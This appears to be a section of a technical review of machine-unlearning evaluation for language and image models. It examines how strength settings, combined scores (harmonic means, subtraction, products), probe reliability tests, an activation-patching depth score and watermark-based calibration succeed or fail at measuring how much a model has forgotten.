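A model's weights determine its behaviour, so trivially they also determine how much it has forgotten on every probe. The RMU result counts against the stronger claim that we can tell how much a model has forgotten from its place on a path or its closeness to another unlearned model. Measured by three probes, all the models on this curve would have forgotten about the same amount, but measured by a fourth, they would differ as much as its scale allows.

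However, Cheng and Amiri found that smooth curves for RMU and two of the other methods can join models that had unlearned poorly. Steady recall along such a curve may just mean that every model on it remembered the articles about equally well.

The barrier also depends on how the two models were trained. The highest barrier on the forget-set scores averaged 3.0 points when both models came from the same procedure with different random seeds, and 8.8 points when only one of them had seen the examples in a planned order of difficulty. A mixture of two unlearned models can therefore retain more of the forget set than either model does.

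Barriers were also lower for larger models and larger forget sets. When the forget set was 1 percent of the data, the highest barrier was 18.1 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 7.5 in the 8-billion-parameter model. When it was 10 percent, the highest barrier fell from 2.9 points in the smaller model to zero in the larger one. But unlearning was worse in these cases, so a low barrier does not indicate thorough forgetting.

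### Image models

Experiments on image models are less directly relevant to our question, but they show some of the same effects more sharply. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) interpolated between Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and versions of it that had unlearned a concept, such as an artistic style. A separate classifier checked whether the concept still appeared in the pictures. Its accuracy stayed near 100 percent over most of the range, then dropped abruptly to 0 at a threshold that differed between concepts. The pictures looked unchanged up to that threshold, so the classifier's cut-off can't fully explain the sudden drop.

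If a developer uses a single coefficient to remove several concepts from an image model, some may be gone while others remain fully intact, so an average of 50 percent forgotten would not accurately describe any of them.

In the same experiments, removing up to twelve concepts together moved the weights about as far from the original as removing one. Removing them one after another moved the weights much further. This held even when both approaches used 2,100 training steps to remove six concepts, so the extra distance wasn't just a result of longer training. Distance from the original depended more on whether the concepts were removed together or one after another than on how much the model had lost.

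In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) tried to make an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training images. They used three unlearning methods and interpolated in a straight line from the original model to each unlearned one. The model closest to a retain model was always the unlearned one, at t = 1, and no intermediate model improved on it.

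They attribute the worse results partway to barriers along the line, but there may be a simpler reason. A retain model got 10.5 percent of the forgotten images wrong, while the three unlearned models got only 0.06, 0.4 and 4.1 percent wrong. All three had forgotten too little, so models only part of the way along the line would be even further from the target. If the line ended in a model that had forgotten too much, it might well pass through one closer to the target.

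A curve with a trained middle point contained better models than the unlearned one at its end. In one case, the unlearned classifier at the end of the curve got 7.0 percent of the forgotten images wrong, while the best model on the curve, somewhere between t = 0.75 and t = 1, got 10.3 percent wrong. Forgetting had therefore passed its final level before the end of the path. The same value of t refers to different models on the curve and on the straight line, even though both have the same ends.

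There may be no single t that suits every forgotten image. Shi and Wang build on a finding by Georgiev and colleagues that different examples come closest to the retain model at different stages of unlearning. If each of 100 examples were equally likely to do so in any of ten training passes, independently of the others, the probability that all would do so in the same pass would be 1 in 10⁹⁹. Shi and Wang concede that real examples are probably correlated, but say their argument requires only that some come closest at different times. They propose using the whole curve instead, but a developer still has to choose one model from it to release.

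### Other strength settings

Like t, the multiplier in task arithmetic isn't comparable across tasks. Shi and Wang set it to 0.9 for two image collections. On one, the classifier got 2.4 percent of the forgotten images wrong, compared with 10.5 percent for the retain model. On the other, the figures were 10.2 and 11.6 percent. When they tried to remove a whole category of images, the classifier forgot either too little or too much, even after they tuned the multiplier extensively.

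RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, picks one layer of the model and a random direction, and trains the model until dangerous passages produce activations that point in that direction. It has a different kind of setting, a coefficient c that sets the length of the target activation. A second training term keeps activations for harmless text where they were.

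*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. With c = 6.5 at the seventh layer, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7 to 28.8 percent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 56.8 percent. A larger c lowered the WMDP scores further but also cut MMLU accuracy significantly, so at high values of c some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model.

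The same c can also produce a great deal of forgetting or almost none, depending on the layer where the developer applies it. A value of 6.5 worked in layers 3 to 10 but largely failed from layer 11 on, where the activations were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed during training. Dang and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed length with a multiple of each activation's original length, which made the method effective in most layers.

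The most common strength setting is a loss weight, which sets how much the forget set counts in training relative to the retain set. One method that Yuan and colleagues tested trains the model to give every possible next word fragment the same probability on the forget set, and weights this part of the loss by α. On TOFU, their combined forgetting score rose with α up to 0.1 and then levelled off. General ability hardly changed, apart from a slight drop at very high α on the smallest forget set.

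Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 doubled the emphasis on forgetting but barely changed the score. The experiments used an α of 0.1 for single requests on TOFU and 1.0 for a series of requests, because some might be harder than others. They used 0.5 to make Llama-3-8B forget real people.

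## What is lost when several test scores are combined into one?

Researchers can't tell from a strength setting alone how much a model has forgotten, so they have to test it. Different probes usually give different results, which researchers often combine into one forgetting score. They have to choose a formula to do this, and different formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Forget quality is a p-value

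TOFU's main score, forget quality, already merges hundreds of measurements. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of truth ratios below each cut-off in the unlearned model and the retain model, and finds the largest gap. If 60 percent of the unlearned model's truth ratios lie below 0.5, against 50 percent of the retain model's, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the gap is 0.1.

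Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.1 gives a forget quality of about 0.04 with 400 questions per model, but about 0.99 with 40. The conventional pass mark is 0.05, so a model with twenty authors to forget (400 questions) narrowly fails and a model with two (40 questions) passes easily, although both are equally far from their retain models. With 40 questions, a model fails only if the gap reaches about 0.30.

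The gap itself is closer to an amount, since extra questions mainly make it more precise. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a software package for unlearning in models that handle images as well as text, uses the gap instead of the p-value. But the gap can be the same whether the unlearned model favours the true answers more or less than the retain model does, so it doesn't distinguish forgetting too little from forgetting too much.

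### Testing the probes

Before combining probes, a researcher might want to know which of them to trust. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their measure of faithfulness, described earlier, is how often a probe scores a model with the target knowledge above one without it. They varied the models' training material so that a probe that merely reacts to the style of TOFU's answers should do badly. Of the 30 models with the knowledge, some learned it from TOFU's own answers, some from reworded answers and some from biographies. Of the 30 without it, some saw no material on the target authors, some saw wrong answers about them and some saw biographies of celebrities.

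They also measured robustness, which is whether a probe's result still holds after the model changes. They started with about 400 unlearned models and kept those that retained at least 80 percent of their general ability and that the probe had classified as unlearned. They then changed these models in two ways.

Quantization stores the weights with less precision, here 4 bits each, to save memory. It adds no knowledge, so a probe that finds more knowledge afterwards must have missed some before. The robustness score is the probe's value before quantization divided by its value after, with a maximum of 1. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0.75. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its explanation fits only this version.)

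In the relearning test, the unlearned model and a retain model train on the forget set for one pass. The robustness score is the retain model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, again with a maximum of 1. If the retain model gains 0.1 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, the score is 0.25. The unlearned model's larger gain suggests that it still had knowledge that the probe did not detect.

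Dorna and colleagues combine the two robustness scores with a harmonic mean, then combine the result with faithfulness in the same way. A harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it stays close to the lowest score. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

| Probe | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
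|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE against a reworded answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest, has the highest combined score of the twelve metrics. The truth ratio and the probability of a reworded answer tie at 0.73. The truth ratio is the best of the twelve at detecting knowledge but often misses what relearning brings back, while the probability of a reworded answer is poor at detection and almost perfect under relearning. Someone choosing between them needs to see the detection and relearning scores separately.

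The overall score can also rank a useless probe above real ones. Dorna and colleagues note that a probe giving every model the same value would be robust but useless, and they use the harmonic mean so that only a probe that is strong in every respect can score highly. But this constant probe would still get 0.5 for faithfulness, the same as guessing. If we count it as fully robust, its overall score is 0.67, higher than two of the twelve real probes. Rescaling faithfulness so that guessing gets 0 would lower the constant probe's overall score to 0.

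### A symmetric formula for robustness

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that the quantization formula gives full marks whenever a probe's score falls. Quantization can damage a model's writing, and this lowers ROUGE regardless of what the model knows. They replace the formula with one that treats rises and falls alike:

robustness = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

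If a score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the old formula gives 1 and the new, symmetric formula gives 0.67. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the old formula gives 0.5 and the new one again gives 0.67. The new formula therefore penalizes falls more and rises less than the old one does. For relearning, the same symmetric formula compares the gains of the unlearned model and the retain model.

Lee and colleagues applied this to 150 unlearned models of the same size and type. ROUGE against a reworded answer scored 0.21 overall, down from 0.72 in the earlier test. The truth ratio dropped from 0.73 to 0.54. Extraction strength rose slightly to 0.88 and remained the best of the original twelve probes.

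The new formula can't be the main reason for the drop to 0.21. Nearly all of the drop comes from relearning, where the score fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Lee and colleagues explain that the unlearned models regained the answers much faster than the retain model learned them. In that case, the new symmetric formula never gives a lower score than the old one. For example, a model that gains four times as much as the retain model scores 0.25 under the old formula and 0.4 under the new one. Much of the change must therefore come from the different pool of models or some detail of the training. Faithfulness scores also changed, although their formula stayed the same. For exact memorization, the share of an answer's word fragments that the model predicts correctly, faithfulness fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

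The harmonic mean then increases the effect of the low relearning score. With ordinary averages at both steps, ROUGE against a reworded answer gets 0.67 rather than 0.21. Even with harmonic means, the useless probe that gives every model the same value would get 0.67, well ahead of the truth ratio, which unlike the probe can detect knowledge.

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. The truth ratio scored 0.99 for relearning in their tests, compared with 0.43 and 0.23 in the two studies of text models. A probe's reliability score evidently depends on the models and data as well as the probe, so an auditor can't apply a score measured on one model to another.

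### Eight methods in three different orders

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU with 400 questions to forget. Their overall score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Forgetting is the harmonic mean of four probes, reversed so that less knowledge gives a higher score. They call this part "memorization".
- Privacy is the harmonic mean of four membership inference results, each scored by how close it is to the retain model's.
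- Utility combines nine tests of general ability with a check that the model still writes fluently about the forgotten authors, all relative to the original model.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three parts, so 18 measurements end up as one number.

IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to reply "I don't know", and AltPO trains it to give plausible false answers. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the probability of the true answer lowered. GradDiff is the version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. The plain averages in the table are this report's own calculations from the first three columns, and the last column leaves out privacy.

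| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Plain average | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
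| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The harmonic mean puts SimNPO first and GradDiff last. GradDiff's score is 3 divided by (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79). The middle term, which is for privacy, is about 333 and the other two are close to 1, so privacy almost entirely determines the result. A plain average of the same three numbers puts GradDiff second. If we leave privacy out, as Dorna and colleagues do for comparison, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO sixth.

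A plain average lets a method make up for terrible privacy by forgetting a lot, while a harmonic mean mostly prevents this. Which is better depends on the purpose. After a deletion request, it matters whether an outsider can tell whose data the company removed, and GradDiff's models fail badly on that. A developer removing dangerous knowledge may not care whether anyone can tell which texts were in the forget set.

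The retain model's score for forgetting is 0.31, presumably because it has learned the style of the answers from the other authors. SimNPO's 0.32 is therefore almost exactly right, and GradDiff's 0.97 indicates severe over-unlearning, yet the formula counts 0.97 as three times as good. As a model moves past the retain model, the forgetting part of the formula goes up and the privacy part goes down.

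As a result, a model can beat the retain model, which is supposed to be the target. A model with 0.6 for forgetting, 0.8 for privacy and full utility would score 0.77, compared with the retain model's 0.58. Without the privacy part, six of the eight methods really do beat it. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the retain model in that ranking too, but the two remaining columns give 0.47.)

### Trading forgetting against general ability

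Any formula that combines forgetting and general ability into one score determines how much lost ability cancels out a given amount of forgetting. The simplest such formula is subtraction. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) have a language model grade answers to reworded questions. They subtract the percentage fall in grades on the retain set from the percentage fall in the worst-case grades on the forget set, and replace negative results with zero. Each point of knowledge lost on the retain set therefore cancels one point of forgetting.

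On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, a method that trains the model to prefer refusals lowered grades by 12.3 percent on the forget set and 17.0 percent on the retain set. Its combined score was zero, the same as for the original model, whose grades had not dropped on either set.

Subtraction also leaves out damage that neither set of questions reveals. On TOFU, a method called JensUn scored 88.3, ahead of RMU with 85.9. But JensUn's model had begun to repeat itself. Its score on a test of repetition, where higher is better, fell from 546 to 236, and its answers beat the original model's in only 11 percent of comparisons. RMU's model scored 540 and won about half. Yüce and colleagues print these checks beside the combined score, but anyone who copies only the combined score into another table will leave out the evidence of damage.

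*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) defines a score called S-unlearning as the product of an unlearning score and a general-ability score. For dangerous knowledge, the unlearning score comes from accuracy on WMDP and the general-ability score from accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, both corrected for guessing.

Suppose an ordinary model gets 55 percent on WMDP and 62 percent on MMLU. Guessing gives 25 percent on both. The model has covered 40 percent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on WMDP, so its unlearning score is 0.60. It has covered 49 percent of the distance on MMLU. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.49 gives a combined score of 0.30, even though nobody has made this model unlearn anything.

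Similarly, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the experiments had S-unlearning scores between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, and RMU didn't change two of those scores. The score is zero only for a model that answers every WMDP question correctly, so an ordinary model's score counts facts it never learned as forgotten. The model in the example also can't score above 0.49 unless its general knowledge improves, while a model with a higher MMLU score has a higher maximum. An S-unlearning score of 0.4 could therefore mean near-total forgetting in one model and much less in another.

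One advantage of multiplying the scores is that a ruined model gets zero. The method that Atil and colleagues propose scored 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.29 for the untouched model. The model's general ability must have fallen to about the level of guessing, because the unlearning score approaches zero only if the model answers nearly every WMDP question correctly.

A plain average gives no such protection. Chen and colleagues average forgetting, general ability and robustness to attacks that try to recover the knowledge. After plain gradient ascent, their model got nothing right on several standard benchmarks and scored 0.066 for general ability. It still scored 0.574 overall, ahead of another method with 0.546 and not far below the untouched model's 0.622, partly because it had the highest robustness score. As Chen and colleagues suggest, an attacker won't recover much from a model that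 can barely answer any question.

Chen and colleagues warn that "Method rankings depend on the aggregation rule". Their two best methods, GradDiff and MIP-Editor, tie with a combined score of 0.647, but GradDiff forgets more, while MIP-Editor, which edits selected paths of neurons, preserves more general ability. If the same three parts of the score were combined with a harmonic mean, MIP-Editor would stay first and GradDiff would fall to fifth.

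A more basic problem with these figures is that the original model and the retain model, which had never seen the material to be forgotten, score almost the same, 0.622 and 0.638. On the forget set, the original model completed 13.5 percent of fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, compared with 12.5 percent for the retain model. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 38.8 and 36.7 percent, so by these measures the original model had hardly anything to forget.

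Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found the same weakness in this benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. They interpret unlearning scores only when the gap between models trained with and without the forget set is at least 0.15, and their training procedure produced a gap of 0.13. This may also be why the truth ratio did so well under relearning in this setting, since a model that barely learned the facts has little to regain.

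### Weights taken from a retrained model

Researchers would not have to choose the relative weights of the scores by hand if they could derive them from data. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) try this in another paper, *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They compared five common scores on 36 unlearned versions of a model that answers questions about images. The scores were accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, membership inference, and two measures of how far the unlearned model's activations and predictions are from a retrained model's.

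These scores produced rankings of the methods that hardly agreed. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.086, so two scores put about 54 percent of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The paper then weighted each score by how well it tracked the distance to a retrained model. Accuracy on the retain set did best, with a correlation of 0.48, while accuracy on the forget set had a correlation of −0.42.

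This replaces one value judgement with another, that similarity to a retrained model is what matters. That is reasonable for deletion requests. A researcher who has the retrained model could report the distance to it directly, so the weights are most useful if they carry over to cases where no such model exists. To test the weights' stability, Khan and colleagues changed them at random 100 times. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.65, with a spread of 0.26. They call this stable, but a correlation of 0.65 means that nearly one pair in five is ranked in a different order.

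Their work on validity checks gives a reason to doubt that any fixed weights would carry over from one unlearned model to another. It covers 234 unlearned models made with six methods at three learning rates. Among models that kept at least 70 percent accuracy on the retain set, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant a closer match with the retrained model's accuracies. Among models below 70 percent, ranking the methods by accuracy on the forget set gave the opposite order, because stronger training had pushed the models past the target. So a weight that suits gentle unlearning is wrong for aggressive unlearning.

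Even among the 170 healthier models, whether unlearning seems to have helped can depend on how much weight each test gets in the combined score. Of these models, 78 percent were closer to the retrained model in accuracy than the original model was, but 94 percent were further from it in their internal activations. Khan and colleagues keep these results separate.

### Why researchers still combine scores

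Separate scores often don't show which method is better. The eight methods that Dorna and colleagues ranked make 28 pairs. Only three of these pairs have a method that matches or beats the other on all three of forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO beats UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO beats IdkDPO on forgetting and ties with it on privacy and utility. For the other 25 pairs, someone has to decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. Combining the scores with a formula at least makes that decision explicit and treats every method the same way.

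Developers face the same choice when they tune a single method. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for each of their methods and had to pick one for each. Automating this choice requires a rule for ranking the results. The rule may first discard some models, such as those that have lost more than 20 percent of their general ability, but it still has to rank the rest.

The score used to pick each method's settings also affects which models are compared. Dorna and colleagues picked settings by forgetting and utility alone, because their privacy scores need a retain model, which developers seldom have. Lee and colleagues used much the same three-part formula but also considered privacy when picking settings. With the same base model and benchmark, GradDiff's score rose from 0.009 to 0.69, and AltPO's rose from 0.15 to 0.78, which put it in first place. The two papers also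 tried somewhat different settings, but GradDiff's privacy score rose from 0.003 to 0.79, which suggests that it had come last mainly because the earlier selection favoured over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues also have their own score, which measures knowledge in the model's internal activations. When they added it to the privacy part, second and third place swapped.

A score that is quick to compute can also be a poor guide to one that takes more work. Yüce and colleagues tuned methods on TOFU using extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, as a quick substitute for grading answers. On a 1-billion-parameter model, their own method scored 0.717 on this measure and a variant of UNDIAL that concentrates on nouns scored 0.712. When a language model graded the resulting models' answers to reworded questions, the combined scores were 78.1 for their method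 and 35.4 for the UNDIAL variant.

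## Do any scores rise in step with a known amount of forgetting?

Even with a better formula for combining scores, we would need calibration to know what a result of 0.5 means. Invented facts make calibration possible. If the forget set covers 20 invented authors, a developer can train one model on all 20, another on 10 and a third on none. The second model lacks half of the material, so a calibrated score should put it halfway between the other two.

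Lee and colleagues, who proposed the symmetric robustness formula, ran this test on their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which they derive from internal activations. UDS ranges from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge erased as thoroughly as in a retain model.

### Moving hidden states between models

A language model passes text through a series of layers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and colleagues mostly used has 16. After each layer, every position in the text has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Activation patching replaces some of these hidden states with those that another model produces from the same text, and measures how the output changes.

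For UDS, the model that receives the hidden states is always the original one. It learned the facts, so its later layers can use any trace of them in those states.

Take the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Only the last two words count, because a model can predict the rest of the sentence without knowing the fact. (Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the factual part of every answer.) The calculation then has five steps:

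1. Record the log-probability that the original model gives to "Historical Fiction".
2. Copy the retain model's hidden states at one layer into the original model, at the positions where it predicts those two words. Let the remaining layers run and record how far the log-probability drops. Repeat this for every layer.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states.
4. At each layer, divide the drop from step 3 by the drop from step 2. This is the erasure ratio. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.
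5. Average the ratios, giving each layer a weight equal to its drop in step 2.

The retain model never learned the fact, so the drop in step 2 shows how much of the fact the original model holds at that layer. If the unlearned model's hidden states cause an equal drop, they contain no more of the fact than the retain model's do. If they cause no drop, the original model can still recover the fact from them.

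The score leaves out layers where the drop in step 2 is 0.05 or less. These are mostly early layers, presumably because later layers can still get the author's name from the rest of the question, which the original model has processed itself. On average, the score uses about 11 of the 16 layers.

Here is an invented example:

| Layer | Drop with retain model | Drop with unlearned model | Erasure ratio |
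|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | left out |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The score is (0.40 × 0.25 + 1.00 × 0.50 + 1.60 × 1.00) / 3.00, or 0.73. An unweighted average of the three ratios would be 0.58. Without the limit, the ratio at layer 15 would be 1.25, and the excess damage there could offset knowledge left in another layer.

Because the erasure ratio compares drops in log-probability, a ratio of 0.5 can correspond to most of the drop in probability. Suppose the original model gives the right words a probability of 0.90, the retain model's hidden states lower this to 0.01, and the unlearned model's lower it to 0.095. The erasure ratio is 0.50, but the unlearned model's hidden states cause 90 percent as large a drop in probability as the retain model's.

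The score for a whole model is the average over all the questions in the forget set.

### The calibration test

TOFU comes with retain models that never saw 2, 10 or 20 of its invented authors. Lee and colleagues used the 20 authors as the forget set and scored each of these models as if it were an unlearned one:

| Authors the model never saw | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
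| 2 of 20 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test's design almost completely determines the first and last rows. In the first, the original model receives its own hidden states, so almost nothing can change. In the last, steps 2 and 3 use the same retain model, so every ratio is exactly 1. Only the other two values for each model size are informative, and they are in the right order and fairly close to 0.10 and 0.50.

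These middle values are averages over facts that a model either saw in training or didn't. If unseen facts scored 0.93 and seen ones 0.06, a 1-billion-parameter model would average 0.15 with two authors missing and 0.50 with ten missing, the averages Lee and colleagues found. The test therefore shows that UDS can estimate the share of missing facts, but not that a single fact can be half forgotten or that a score of 0.5 on one fact would mean it was.

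The same average of 0.5 could come from a model that has lost ten authors completely and kept the other ten, or from one in which every fact scores 0.5. If all 20 authors had asked for deletion, the difference would matter to the ten whose facts the first model retained.

The score also falls slightly as models grow. Lee and colleagues attribute this to larger models' hidden states changing less when a little training data is left out. If so, part of the 0.15 in the smaller models comes from general differences between two training runs, and the same score can correspond to different shares of missing facts in models of different sizes.

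Each of the four models in the test either had or had not trained on a given author, so none contained suppressed knowledge. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds this case by comparing diagnostic scores against three reference models, in which the knowledge is present, absent or suppressed. It also scores reference models trained with other random seeds, to see how much a result varies by chance, and repeats each comparison on invented entities that no model learned about. If a score falls for those entities too, it reflects general damage to the model.

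### Detecting knowledge

UDS is very good at detecting whether a model has the facts at all. Lee and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on models with and without the facts, and UDS got 0.971, the highest result among the 20 scores tested.

A value of 0.77 best separated the two groups, and Lee and colleagues suggest it as a cut-off for calling a model erased. The cut-off is presumably below 1 because models that never learned the facts still differ from the one retain model that defines the scale. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, deals with this variation by retraining ten models without the forget set and using the range of their results as the reference.

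But a model can pass a cut-off for the average while still knowing part of the forget set. With the per-fact scores assumed above (0.93 for forgotten facts and 0.06 for remembered ones), a model that had forgotten 18 authors and remembered the other two perfectly would score about 0.84 and pass.

UDS also changes little under quantization and relearning, with robustness scores of 0.97 and 0.90 on the symmetric formula. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers could skip repeating their tests after such changes. These figures cover only models that already counted as erased under UDS, so they are weak evidence of how stable a score of 0.3 or 0.5 would be.

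### Two readings of the same hidden states

The logit lens, another way to look inside a model, applies the model's final output step directly to a layer's hidden state to get word probabilities. Lee and colleagues used it to build a 0-to-1 score with the same retain model, kind of ratio and weighting. They then compared the two scores on a question whose answer is "historical fiction", using a model trained with IdkDPO to reply "I don't know".

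The logit lens gave 0.80 and UDS gave 0.21. In the listed layers from 7 to 13, the fact looked completely erased through the logit lens, while the UDS ratios were between 0 and 0.23. At the last layer, both methods gave 0.25.

Lee and colleagues think unlearning shifted the hidden states into a form that the output step can't decode directly. UDS first passes the states through the original model's remaining layers, which can convert them back into a decodable form. At the last layer, there are no remaining layers to do this, so the two methods agree.

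UDS better indicates whether the fact is still in the unlearned model, since the original model recovered most of it. But that recovery requires the original model, so an outsider who has only the unlearned model might find the fact harder to recover than a score of 0.21 suggests.

### An average over unlike questions

One model trained with IdkNLL, the other "I don't know" method, had an overall score of 0.076. Lee and colleagues break this down by type of question:

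| Type of answer | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

The 21 yes-or-no questions are 6 percent of the total but contribute almost half of the overall score of 0.076. The other 340 questions average 0.042. No group of questions scores close to the overall figure, so it doesn't describe how the model handles any group.

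The score also depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark includes. If half had been yes-or-no questions, the same model would have scored 0.33.

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts an answer of "yes", so learning to say it changes the deeper layers. It doesn't contradict an answer that is a book title, and training on those questions changes little more than the output. A strength of UDS is that it can show this kind of detail, because it scores every question and layer separately. Membership inference scores, scaled by closeness to the retain model, were about 0 for every version of IdkNLL, while UDS ranged from 0.04 to 0.25.

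### Limits of the depth score

The scale of UDS comes from the retain model, which developers seldom have. Without one, they can skip step 2 and average the drops caused by the unlearned model's hidden states. Lee and colleagues did this for 150 unlearned models and got almost the same ranking as with UDS, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.994, where 1 means identical order. But without the retain model, the scale has no upper end. An average drop of 0.8 can be compared with a drop of 0.6 in another version of the model, but neither shows the share of complete forgetting.

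Capping each ratio at 1 hides over-unlearning, because a model with ruined hidden states can get the same score as one that matches the retain model. Lee and colleagues recommend also checking general ability, which would catch widespread damage but could miss damage confined to the forget set.

A model can score well on depth and badly on membership inference. UNDIAL's selected model had a depth score of 0.871, the highest of eight methods and well above the cut-off, but its membership inference score was 0.091, where 1 would mean a match with the retain model. AltPO did well on both, with 0.816 and 0.952. The membership score falls when a model differs from the retain model in either direction, so UNDIAL's 0.091 could mean that its outputs still looked too familiar or that they had become abnormally unfamiliar. In either case, an outsider could tell which data the developer had tried to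 remove, even though the facts themselves seem to be mostly gone.

All these results come from TOFU, where each answer contains a short fact that can be marked in advance. Lee and colleagues leave open how the method would work for long passages or for knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning to use. For a capability such as the one WMDP tests, there is no retain model to set the scale and often no particular words to mark.

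### Watermarks and the share of an owner's texts

In *WaterDrum*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025) try to create a calibrated score that works without a retain model by marking the training data in advance.

Each text owner first has a language model paraphrase their text. It might change "The cat caught the rat" to "The rat was captured by the cat". A secret key slightly shifts the paraphraser's choice of words, and over a long text these choices form a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. A model trained on the paraphrases reproduces some of the pattern when it writes about the same material. The owner then prompts that model and uses the key to score its answers. The expected score is zero if the model never trained on the paraphrases.

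This gives the scale a zero point that doesn't depend on a retrained model. The model's score before unlearning counts as 1.

To test partial forgetting, Lu and colleagues collected 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers in 20 subjects, treated each subject as a separate owner, and chose one subject as the forget set. They retrained Llama-2-7B on the other subjects plus varying shares of the forget set, and checked whether the score was proportional to the share. A straight line through zero fitted the results with an R² of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was 0.650 for ROUGE and −253 for a test of factual recall.

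The large negative R² looks worse than it is, because even a score that follows the share perfectly can get one if it doesn't start at zero. Suppose a score rises from 0.6 to 1.0 in equal steps as the share goes from 0 to 1. The best line through zero has an R² of −5, but subtracting 0.6 from every value would raise this to 1. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that existing scores can meet their standard once the retain model's value is subtracted, but they object that nobody has that value in practice. So the comparison mainly shows that the watermark, unlike the other scores, provides a zero point.

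The amount here is the share of one owner's texts that still influence the model's wording, not how much information the model holds. Lu and colleagues added exact copies of the forget set to the retain set, under another owner's key, so a model retrained on that retain set still contains all the information in the deleted abstracts. WaterDrum still separated kept data from deleted data, with an AUC of 0.957, while ROUGE did worse than guessing. This result suits a news agency that wants its own articles out of a model that also trained on a rival's reports of the same events. It would be the wrong result for dangerous knowledge, for which Lu and colleagues recommend direct questions.

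The calibration also relies on retrained models, which have not been trained to withhold text. A model that has learned to refuse outputs none of the owner's text, so it should score near zero however much of that text it retains. As with UDS, the middle of the scale comes from including some whole abstracts in the training data and leaving others out.

The method can't help with models already trained on unmarked text. Its results also depend on the type of watermark. Of the four Lu and colleagues tried, two gave a nearly proportional score and two failed badly, with an R² of about −17.

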